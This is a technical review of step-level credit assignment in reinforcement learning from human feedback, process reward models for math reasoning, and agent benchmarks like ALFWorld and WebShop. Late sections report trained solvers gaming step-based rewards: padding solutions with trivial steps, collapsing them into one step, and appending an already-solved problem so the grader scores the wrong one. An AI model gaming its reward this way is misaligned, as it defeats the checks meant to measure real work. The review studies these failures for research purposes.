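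Success fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly more agents reached the water all five times with $\gamma = 0$ than with $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03) or $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The groups were small, with 7 to 10 trainers each, but the result agrees with the one from mountain car.

The trainers did adapt to the agent they had. With $\gamma = 0$, every trainer gave more praise than blame, while with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more blame. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water were those with the highest ratios of praise to blame. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers left at least one positive circuit in the maze, including half of those who had given mostly blame. (Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated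 Reward*, an earlier account of the work, put the share at 66.7%, lower than the 83% in the later count.)

These results help explain why earlier projects with human trainers discounted future reward so heavily. When the reward comes from a program, researchers rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that most of these projects had used values between 0.7 and 0.9, or 0 in the case of TAMER. One had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its size. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Designers had apparently settled on short-sighted agents because those were the ones people could train.

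### When the goal leads back to the start

In Knox and Stone's third experiment, the frog returned to the start whenever it reached its goal, the water, and the agent treated the whole session as one continuing task. Reaching the goal no longer stopped the agent from receiving more praise, and adding the same amount to every reward no longer changed which policy was best.

Agents now did about equally well with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. They did worse only with $\gamma = 1$, which is unsurprising in a task without an end, and the difference was marginal (p = 0.057 against 0.99). With $\gamma$ at 0.9 or below, agents that received more praise relative to blame were now more successful.

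Knox and Stone also took the agents that had reached the water five times and started them from each of ten squares off the usual route. Of the 19 trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 found the water from every square. Then they blocked the route just before the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 trained with $\gamma = 0.9$, one of 12 trained with $\gamma = 1$, and none of the agents with lower discount factors. A myopic agent has learned only which move earns approval in each square, so when the route is blocked it needs a person to judge the new moves. A far-sighted agent, which plans with the feedback, can learn where the goal is. The first test has a confounding factor, because agents with different discount factors may have differed in how often they visited the off-route squares during training.

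A far-sighted agent can still get stuck in a loop even if it starts a new task whenever it finishes one. Suppose an approver in the software task scores steps by action value. Writing the test earns 0.8 and using it earns 0.9, an average of 0.85 per step, while revising the test earns 0.8 per step, so the agent finishes the task. If the approver scored each revision at 0.86, the agent would keep revising because that would earn more per step than finishing.

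The agent's success also depended on the maze being small. The agent recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a task with a huge number of states. Knox and Stone therefore tested an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that explored possible paths of up to 40 moves from its current position, so it mostly updated the values of nearby squares. This agent took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every square.

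They suspect that generous trainers are again part of the cause. Every square starts with a value of 0, and praise raises the value of the squares around the agent while distant ones stay at 0, so the agent prefers to stay where it has already been. The trainer could correct this by praising moves near the water, but only once the agent goes there. With this local planning, restarting at the goal did not clearly improve success. After completing a perfect run, 4 of 11 agents relapsed in the version that restarted at the goal and 7 of 9 in the version that ended there, but with so few agents the difference could be chance.

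Restarting was more useful in mountain car, where the agent also updated mostly nearby states. It improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 153 steps per run at 0.99. Performance was still poor above 0.9. The best result, at 0.7, was only 8.4 steps per run better than the myopic agent's, and the difference was not significant.

The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. A trainer can succeed without the pit by punishing everything, because the agent will head for the only exit, but with the pit this strategy is likely to teach the agent to enter it. Restarting combined with full planning again did better than the other versions in all six comparisons, four of them significant at the 5% level. When the task ended at the water or the pit, more agents succeeded with local planning than with full planning (p = 0.04 on the main measure).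 Knox and Stone think the weaker, local planner was less likely to find the positive circuits.

Knox and Stone recommend that designers either use a myopic agent or make the task continuing. For present applications they advise the myopic agent, since local planning is hard to avoid in complex tasks. The trainer, rather than the agent, then has to do the forecasting and, in their word, "micromanage" the agent's behaviour. They also warn that a different interface, set of instructions or task might produce different results.

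### Feedback as a message

One explanation of these failures, given in *People Teaching with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), is that trainers reward a step to tell the agent that the step was right, not to give the agent something to collect. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recounts Ho and colleagues' finding that people could not teach standard reinforcement learners to follow a path through a three-by-three grid. The learners often found a loop with a positive total reward and stayed in it. A learner that treated each reward or punishment as a signal of whether the action was correct was much easier to train.

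Chuang and colleagues tested more kinds of learner to see which ones match what people expect of a student. Participants had to teach a dog to walk towards the door of its home from each of four tiles in a row. The dog started on the tile next to the door, so to give feedback about the other tiles, participants first had to make it move away by punishing the correct move or rewarding the wrong one. Once the dog had reached the far end, they had to reverse that lesson. Participants gave feedback between −1 and 1 and had 40 steps per dog, while an optimal teacher needs 11 on average.

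The study recruited 791 people and analysed 749, who trained three dogs each. Chuang and colleagues left out 203 dogs that had learned in fewer steps than the optimal teacher needs, and attributed these cases mostly to luck or a misunderstanding of the goal. Before giving a rating, half of the participants could see how each possible rating would change the dog's preferences, and the other half could not. The ranges below cover both groups.

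| How the dog learned | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0$ | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.45$ | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 22–25% |
| Adding up the feedback on each action | 30–33% |
| Averaging the feedback on each action | 26–27% |

People were about twice as successful at training the myopic Q-learner as the far-sighted one. Chuang and colleagues prove that an optimal teacher can train all the dogs equally fast, so they attribute the differences to people's assumptions about learners. But in the proof, the teacher can give a reward of any size, while the participants' slider only ranged from −1 to 1. That limit may explain some of the far-sighted dog's disadvantage.

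The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that a learner only needs to treat feedback as a comment on the action. Both of those dogs did so and ignored later rewards, yet people succeeded in training them much less often than the myopic Q-learner. The dog that averaged its feedback was also a myopic Q-learner, and differed only in how quickly new feedback replaced old. The Q-learners in the table moved 90% of the way to each new rating, while the averaging dog gave every past rating equal weight. This makes training harder in a task where the trainer has to teach one thing and then its opposite. An approver who changes their mind about a kind of step would have the same difficulty with such a learner.

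Participants also changed their ratings as the dog learned. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's ratings for each action on each tile and gave the shuffled ratings to simulated learners 1,000 times. None of these learners reached the target behaviour, so the timing of the ratings mattered as well as their average. The preview of the dog's preferences did not significantly change how often people succeeded, though it slightly reduced the number of steps successful participants needed. If this holds for larger tasks, showing approvers how a verdict will change the agent may not help them much.

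Mark Ho was an author of the virtual-dog study, the 2019 paper and this one, so the agreement among them is not independent replication. Knox and Stone's results come from another group and agree with these studies on myopic learning.

### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

When people choose between two short stretches of behaviour, they may go by the reward each one collects or by how little it departs from the best possible decisions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested both assumptions. They call the departure *regret*. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a stretch from $s_0$ to $s_T$ is

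$$\text{regret} = V_*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V_*(s_T)\Big],$$

where $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. The bracket is what the agent can still achieve in total after behaving this way, so regret is the amount it has thrown away. When two stretches start in the same state, $V_*(s_0)$ cancels in the comparison, and regret ranks them as the bootstrapped return does if the person's forecasts equal the best values.

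Suppose each move costs 1 and the aim is to reach a goal. One stretch takes two moves towards the goal and another takes two moves away from it. Both collect −2, so a person who judged only the reward would have no preference. The first stretch has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. In the model, the probability of preferring stretch 1 is

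$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}},$$

which is 0.98 here. Knox and colleagues also describe a car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first car, because the scrape has a cost and the crash has not happened yet.

The researchers tested which model describes people better using Mechanical Turk workers and a delivery task on a grid. The reward was −1 for each move on a white road, −2 for each move on brick, +1 for a coin, −1 for a roadblock, +50 for reaching the destination, and −50 for running into a sheep. The test covered 1,812 human preferences, according to Knox's slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*. The researchers repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the data and used it to predict the remaining tenth. The regret model predicted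 the choices better, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better policies.

This supports the view that people's judgments contain a forecast of what comes after the behaviour they have seen, but it doesn't establish which continuation they have in mind. In the regret model, it is the best possible one, while the virtual-dog study found that people also consider what the learner normally does. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. People can nearly always do so on a delivery map with a visible destination, but whether an approver can do so in an unfamiliar codebase is the main uncertainty.

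The experiment also provides little evidence about how people treat luck, because every action in the delivery task had a predictable result. When chance is involved, full regret measures the quality of the decision regardless of its outcome, so buying a lottery ticket scores badly even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that instructions and the interface influence which they choose. An approver can reward a lucky outcome only when giving feedback after the result is known.

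In the slides, Knox uses regret to explain how developers train chatbots on human preferences. People compare single replies, and the training maximises the score of each reply by itself, even though the conversation will continue. If the scores were rewards, this would amount to setting $\gamma = 0$ for no stated reason. The practice makes sense if the scores are closer to optimal advantages, because the people who compared the replies have already considered where each might lead. The delivery experiment did not involve conversations, so this interpretation still needs its own test.

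### Which action a signal refers to

An agent that acts without waiting for its trainer faces a second credit assignment problem. It has to work out which action the trainer was judging, as well as which action caused a result. MacGlashan and colleagues report that people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time a reward arrived. If the learner credited the latest decision, it would often reward a later action than the one the trainer meant.

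Knox and Stone handled this by dividing each signal among recent steps, according to how likely each was to be the target. In the maze, they assumed that a key press referred to a moment between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If a press comes 0.3 seconds after the frog begins a new move, the target lies between 0.1 seconds before the move began and 0.15 seconds after, so the previous move receives 40% of the credit and the new one 60%. The shares always add up to 1, so the trainer's total feedback stays the same, but when the agent moves quickly, each step's score mixes feedback meant for different steps.

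The robot version of COACH shifts each feedback signal back by a fixed number of steps, then spreads it over earlier steps with a fading eligibility trace. The trainer can choose among traces that fade at different speeds to indicate whether a reward is for the last moment or a longer stretch of behaviour.

An approval system can avoid the delay problem by making the agent wait for each verdict, as the dogs did in both virtual-dog experiments, but the approver then has to respond at every step. If the agent keeps working while the approver reads, the system has to match each verdict to a step, because even a prompt reaction comes two to eight commands late when the agent issues ten commands a second.

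## Experiments with step labels in mathematical reasoning

The people who trained virtual dogs and frogs knew the right route before they gave any feedback. People who judge a language model's solution to a hard mathematics problem often don't know the right approach, but a program can check the final answer. Researchers can therefore compare a person's verdict on a step with whether the solution goes on to reach the correct answer. This makes mathematics a good subject for testing whether an approver's "yes" means that the step is valid or that it makes success more likely.

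Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and finds the right answer, 5,050, with probability 0.7. The table shows four possible next steps. The success rates are invented, except for the second, which assumes that the model gets each of the 98 remaining additions right with probability 0.99.

| Next step | Valid? | Success rate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | Yes | 0.70 | 0 |
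| Add one number at a time, starting with 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, for 50 pairs of 101 | Yes | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| "Any list of numbers averages halfway between its smallest and largest, so these average 50.5" | No | 0.95 | +0.25 |

Restating the question is valid but useless. The claim about averages is false in general (1, 2 and 9 average 4, not 5), but it holds for this list and leads to the right answer. An approver who checks validity accepts the first three steps, while one who checks whether a step raises the chance of success accepts the last two. The success rate after a step is its action value, and the change in success rate from before the step is its advantage.

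### Labels from people

Early instructions to annotators mixed the two meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a definition from Uesato et al. (2022), in which a step contains a "significant error" if its reasoning is incorrect or if the model can't reach the right solution without revising the step. The first condition concerns validity, but the second requires a forecast of whether the model could still succeed with the step left as it is.

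Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer to grade-school math problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two methods led to similar final performance in that study, but step feedback led to fewer right answers based on wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues, at the AI company OpenAI, then repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. Their annotators produced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The annotators marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid).

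Lightman and colleagues trained a large step-level reward model on these labels and used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was right for 78.2% of a set of test problems. A model trained only on final answers did worse, but the two had been trained on different solutions. The annotators had mostly seen convincing solutions with wrong answers, while the other model was trained on a larger, unselected sample. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-level model replaced the annotators and every reward model was trained on the same solutions. Models trained on step labels still did better. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large step-level model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

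These labels mostly record validity. The neutral label could have separated merely valid steps from helpful ones, but later users of the data often merged it with the positive label. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step models beyond mathematics, separates them in its labelling rubric. A GOOD step must be correct, fit the context and show a reasonable direction, while an OK step is correct but redundant or makes little progress. Even so, the rubric doesn't require predicting where a step will lead, since a step that turns out to lead the wrong way can still be GOOD if the approach was logical. The rubric also marks a step BAD if checking it takes extensive effort, so an approver who followed it would reject some correct steps.

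### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to compute step labels automatically. The best-known method, Math-Shepherd, stops a solution after a given step, has a model complete it several times, and measures the proportion of completions that reach the known answer. This proportion estimates the step's action value under the model that completes the solution.

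Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this method with eight rollouts per step on about 500,000 problems. (This Zhang is not the one who surveyed human feedback.) Eight rollouts give a rough estimate. If the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ rollouts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

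which for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 8$ is 0.18. For the difference between two such steps it is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.18$, or 0.25. Two steps that are exactly equally good will appear to differ by 0.25 or more 45% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes 200 rollouts of each step.

A cruder label avoids some of this noise. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) counts the steps so far as correct if any rollout from that point succeeds. With eight rollouts, a step with a true success rate of 0.5 is marked incorrect only once in 256 times. But a step with a success rate of 0.1 is marked correct 57% of the time, whether it is a sound step in a very hard problem or an error from which the model sometimes recovers. The rule cannot distinguish these cases because the rollouts measure only how often the model succeeds.

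Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed, and the resulting step models got worse as the threshold rose. As in the software task, a fixed threshold on action value rejects sound steps when the problem is hard. Zhang and colleagues also tried training on the proportion of rollouts that succeeded, which worked substantially worse than yes-or-no labels once they had filtered out unreliable labels. They attribute this to the noise of using only eight rollouts and to completely correct steps scoring below 1 whenever the model may still fail later.

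*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* also reduces computation by using binary search to find the first error. The method tests the middle of a solution, continues in the half that must contain the error, and repeats. A 32-step solution takes about five tests instead of 32. The search works if rollouts succeed before the first error and fail after it, so it can miss a step like the false claim about averages.

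### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success. They measure the change with rollouts from a separate policy, the *prover*, and add it to the usual reward for a right final answer. The agent's own advantages would contribute nothing new. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\alpha$ the weight on the step score, the combined score would be

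$$Q_\pi + \alpha A_\pi = (1+\alpha)Q_\pi - \alpha V_\pi.$$

The last term depends only on the state, so it cancels in the average update, as the approver's leniency does in COACH. The average update therefore equals the update from final answers multiplied by a constant.

The prover also has to be of suitable strength. A prover that can solve the problem from anywhere succeeds after a good step and after a bad one, so both changes are close to 0. A prover that almost always fails has the same difficulty. Setlur and colleagues construct provers of different strengths by letting the agent make $K$ attempts and keeping the best. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and a perfect checker picks the winner, the prover succeeds with probability

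$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.3 after one step and 0.1 after another:

| Prover | Success after the better step | Success after the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very weak model | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The agent itself | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Best of 4 doubles the difference, but each rollout uses four attempts. Eight rollouts use 32 attempts and separate the two steps by about two standard errors, and 32 single attempts by the agent separate them about as well. In this example, the stronger prover increases the reward for the better step but does not provide more evidence about which step is better.

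Jia and colleagues' theorem shows that the advantages of any reference policy are safe to add up, but not that they are informative. Setlur and colleagues prove that the gain from a small update grows with how widely the prover's scores vary across the agent's steps, and shrinks if those scores rank the steps very differently from the agent's own results. By this measure, a prover weaker than the agent can still help it.

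Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on competition problems with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the results agreed with it. When the smallest model searched for solutions, best of 4 was a better prover than best of 2 or best of 32. The largest model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. In reinforcement learning, the step scores raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over training on final answers alone, and the smallest model needed only about a sixth of the data to match the accuracy of final-answer training. When steps were rewarded by a strong prover's action values, the model learned only to rephrase the question, much as an agent that sums action values in the software task keeps revising its test.

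### Which labels find errors?

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses human labels to test whether a step model can find errors. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each of 3,400 solutions from twelve language models. They marked only the earliest error because later steps can follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes it debatable whether those steps are right.

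The annotators found errors in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets that include Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). These rates describe models from 2024, but they show how common flawed steps can be in solutions that reach the right answer. Scoring steps by rollouts would tend to favor such steps, and more often as the problems get harder.

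Zhang and colleagues compared step models trained on three kinds of labels. On ProcessBench, they measured how often each model found the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepted a correct one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0. They also had each step model choose the best of eight solutions and counted how often the chosen answer was right.

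| Source of the labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, and rollouts were best for choosing answers. This result is expected if human labels record validity and rollouts record the chance of success, because each did best on the test of what it records. The ranking for choosing answers is weak evidence, though, because the best three models are within one percentage point of each other and none did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

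The comparison with human labels is also confounded, because PRM800K contains different problems and solutions. Only the second and third rows use the same data, and the judge beat the rollouts there by 6.4 points. That advantage depended on the difficulty of the problems. On grade-school problems, rollouts scored 74.0, ahead of human labels at 68.2 and the judge at 60.9. On Omni-MATH, rollouts scored 19.8, behind human labels at 44.3 and the judge at 36.1. Rollouts are therefore a reasonable substitute for validity when errors nearly always lead to wrong answers, but a poor one when solutions with errors often still reach the right answer.

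The gap was widest for solutions that had a right answer but a flawed step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these cases, and one trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%. Both figures are averages over the four problem sets, one of which contains only seven such cases. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which rollouts and the judge gave the same location for the error. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A larger-scale version of the same method produced a model that located the error in 53.9% of the cases with a right answer and a flawed step.

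How the scores should be combined also depends on which meaning they have. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are valid, the product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions this way. If the scores are success rates, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In the sum from 1 to 100, the step that pairs the numbers scores 0.95. If the solution first restates the question, that step scores 0.70, and the product falls to 0.67 even though the chance of success is still 0.95. For models trained on rollouts, Zhang and colleagues made better choices using only the last step's score. For models trained on human or judged labels, the product or the lowest score worked better.

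### Step labels without known answers

Rollouts can label steps only when the correct answer is already known. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement by having a language model check each solution 16 times and labeling each step with the majority verdict. A step model trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from a single check and 66.4 when they came from a single check with access to the correct answer.

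Rahman and colleagues think the reference answer misled the checker, which passed flawed steps when the final answer was right and faulted sound steps when it was wrong. If so, knowing the result can make judgments of the reasoning worse, which is a weakness of hindsight feedback. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to establish this. Better evidence for the majority vote comes from 788 steps that the researchers labelled without seeing the model's labels. The vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

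Known answers are still useful for labeling steps quickly. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace rollouts with a model's probabilities for the right answer and several wrong ones. A step's score is the rise in the right answer's log probability minus the average rise for the wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, it scores $\ln 2 - \ln 0.5 = 1.39$. A step that only restates the question scores close to 0. This form of bootstrapping took 84% less time than rollouts, and step models trained on the resulting scores did better on several tests of step judgment. The scores for early steps were noisy, so Lee and colleagues also tried combining the scores with rollouts.

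Human and other direct step labels still have an advantage in finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports that labels of individual steps remain particularly important on ProcessBench. The best overall result in its comparison came from Zhang and colleagues' January 2025 step model, which was trained on much more step-level data than the others. A model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

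### What happens when an agent learns from step labels

A step model that finds errors well can still be a bad source of reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a model to solve problems using a reward of

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is how many of them the step model accepts, and $y$ is its verdict on the whole solution, 1 or 0. The solver learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If a failed solution has one bad step out of four, it earns $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. With 36 more trivial steps, it earns $0.4 \times 39/40 = 0.39$ without being any closer to the answer. This was the worst of the four rewards they tested.

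Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, and the solver learned to put its whole solution into one step. Without format rules, a solver also learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The step model then graded the wrong problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

In Rahman and colleagues' main reinforcement learning result, the solver averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. This does not show that step scores are good rewards, because the solver's only reward was the step model's final verdict on each solution. Having the step model write out its reasons for every step before giving that verdict helped considerably. On three benchmarks, one way of using the step verdicts scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. This method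 stopped rewarding bad steps in successful solutions and penalizing good steps in failed ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, it also led to padding.

Step credit is also limited when the agent never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a search puzzle. Ten paths of ten points each lead out from a centre, and the model has to give the path to a named end point. The model never found the correct path. Training on final results could not work, since every attempt received a reward of 0. A method that scores each step by the change in the model's own success rate also failed, because that rate was 0 before and after every step.

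Setlur and colleagues' method should have an advantage here, because the prover can succeed where the agent can't. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers based on models that solved 65% and 85% of the puzzles. These provers gave about half or more of the steps a nonzero score, but the agent still never solved a puzzle, and its output often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers' scores did not match what the agent could do. Ross and Bagnell's learner on the narrow road has a similar problem, since it copies a choice that is good only for a better driver.

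Adding easier puzzles to the training data worked, with rewards only for final results. When puzzles with five paths of five points were mixed in equal share with the hard ones, the model learned a search method that it could extend to the hard puzzles. Puzzles with only two paths did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. All the methods worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20% on easier puzzles. The study used one small model, one kind of puzzle and the researchers' own versions of the methods, so it does not prove that step credit always fails when the model starts with a success rate of zero.

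### If the question is only whether the step looks right

A person who approves steps by asking "does this look right?" gives a validity label. The label doesn't change when the model improves or another model takes over. In mathematics, it also makes forecasting much less necessary, because if every step is valid and the last one gives an answer, the answer is correct, whatever the model's success rate. Zheng and colleagues' annotators came close to this ideal, since fewer than 1% of the solutions had a wrong answer but no error they could find.

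The software task has no such guarantee, since the agent can write a flawless test and then ignore it. Even in mathematics, checking that a step is valid does not move the work forward. The approver accepts the restatement of the question and would accept it a tenth time. A limit on the number of steps would stop the repetition without requiring the approver to make predictions. But to favour pairing the numbers over adding them one at a time, the approver has to judge whether a step brings the solution closer than the alternatives would.

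That question may be much harder to answer consistently. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of an agent that searches for information, and compared its labels with those of a more advanced model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels agreed closely on whether answers were right (0.82) and moderately on searches (0.52), but hardly at all on whether a reasoning step provided new, useful information (0.12). Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, and both judges were models, so human approvers might agree more.

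Judging validity is also harder without knowing how to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators only to find mistakes, but those who weren't sure how to solve the problem hesitated, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers then provided reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked because no three of up to five annotators agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept that contained an error, the first three annotators had agreed on its location less than half the time. Someone approving new work has no reference solution and may face the kind of cases that the team discarded.

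Rejecting a flawed step that would have led to the right answer can lower the chance of success on the current task. In the sum from 1 to 100, a model that can no longer use its false rule about averages may go back to a success rate of 0.7. Rejecting the step is still worthwhile if the approvals will be used to train the model, because the same rule gives the wrong total for 1, 2 and 9.

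## Experiments with step credit for agents on long tasks

An agent that works in software or on the web sees only part of its environment and changes it as it acts, whereas a mathematical solution is fully visible and an error in it affects nothing else. In ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, the agent may have to find a potato before heating it, without being told which cupboard to open. In WebShop, a simulated shop, it searches for a product, selects options and makes a purchase it cannot undo. AppWorld's tasks span several apps and include actions such as changing alarms or sending messages. In each benchmark, a program checks the final result, so researchers can test a source of step credit by measuring how often an agent trained with it succeeds.

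The usual starting point is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and every step of attempt $i$ receives the same advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the final reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group of attempts. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the task. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, found that this was the case for 9 of 16 groups at the start of training in ALFWorld, and for 14 of 16 in WebShop.

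### Credit from comparing attempts

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for moments when several attempts passed through the same state and compares what happened next. It adds a second term to GRPO's advantage:

$$A^{\text{step}}_{i,t} = G_{i,t} - \text{mean of } G \text{ over all steps taken from the same state}, \qquad G_{i,t} = \gamma^{T_i - t} R_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the attempt's last step. One variant also divides by the standard deviation.

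Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the software task, with $\gamma = 1$. Four patch immediately, and two of those succeed. The other four write the test first; three use it and succeed, and one ignores it and fails. The mean reward is 0.625, so GRPO (without dividing by the standard deviation) gives −0.625 to both steps of the attempt that ignored its test, including the sensible decision to write one. GiGPO's extra term compares the second step only across the four attempts that wrote a test. Their mean reward is 0.75, so ignoring the test gets −0.75 and using it gets +0.25. These values estimate the advantage under the agent's current policy without anyone having to forecast it, but they are very noisy because each rests on a handful of attempts.

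In Fan and colleagues' own runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, GiGPO succeeded more often than GRPO, at 86.6% against 63.7% in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms and 66.1% against 59.1% in WebShop. But GiGPO cannot assign step credit at a state that only one attempt reached, and it can mistake different states for the same one. A WebShop page does not show which options the agent has already selected, as Fan and colleagues note. Two attempts on the same product page may therefore be in different positions, but a method that groups attempts by the visible page treats them as the same.

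GraphGPO, a later method, combines all the attempts at a task into a map and scores each step by how many moves the resulting state is from success. With the usual settings, a step that completes the task scores 10, one that leaves the agent one move away scores 2, and one that leaves it two moves away scores 0.4. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MileGPO* that when two attempts took different actions from the same state, GraphGPO gave both actions the same score 54% of the time in ALFWorld and 73% in WebShop.

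MileGPO breaks the ties with milestones, which are states that successful attempts passed through. The initial score of a milestone $v$ is

$$S(v) = \max(p(v) - \bar p,\, 0) + m(v) + 0.25\,C(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the success rate of attempts that visited $v$, $\bar p$ is the success rate of the whole group, $m(v)$ is the share of successful attempts that visited $v$, and $C(v)$, between 0 and 1, measures how well connected the state is. In the eight software attempts, having a test scores $0.125 + 0.6$, plus up to 0.25 for connections. States that only failures visited, and that recur among them, become traps. MileGPO then scores a step as

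$$r_t = 10 \times 0.2^{\,d} + 2.5\,(\delta^+_t - \delta^-_t),$$

where $d$ is the distance left to success, $\delta^+$ is how much closer the step came to a highly scored milestone, and $\delta^-$ how much closer it came to a trap. Moving away from a milestone costs nothing, so unlike potential-based shaping these corrections do not cancel around a loop. A learner that added them up might circle. MileGPO credits each step only with its own score, and compares it only with other steps from the same state.

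It also rechecks every milestone, because successful attempts pass through many states that had no part in the success. It raises a milestone's score if the step into it made local progress or succeeded more often than the alternatives from the same state. Without this recheck, success in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms fell from 94.6% to 90.9%, and in WebShop from 78.6% to 77.2%. When Qian and colleagues also gave all milestones equal weight, success fell to 89.7% and 73.8%, below their rerun of GraphGPO without any milestones (91.5% and 74.8%).

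The evidence for MileGPO's lead is weaker than the small reported deviations suggest, because they come from repeated tests of a single training run. Its WebShop result is also no better than GraphGPO's published 78.7%. MileGPO scored about 17 points higher than published GRPO results in ALFWorld and about 7 points higher in WebShop, but the GRPO runs were not matched to its own.

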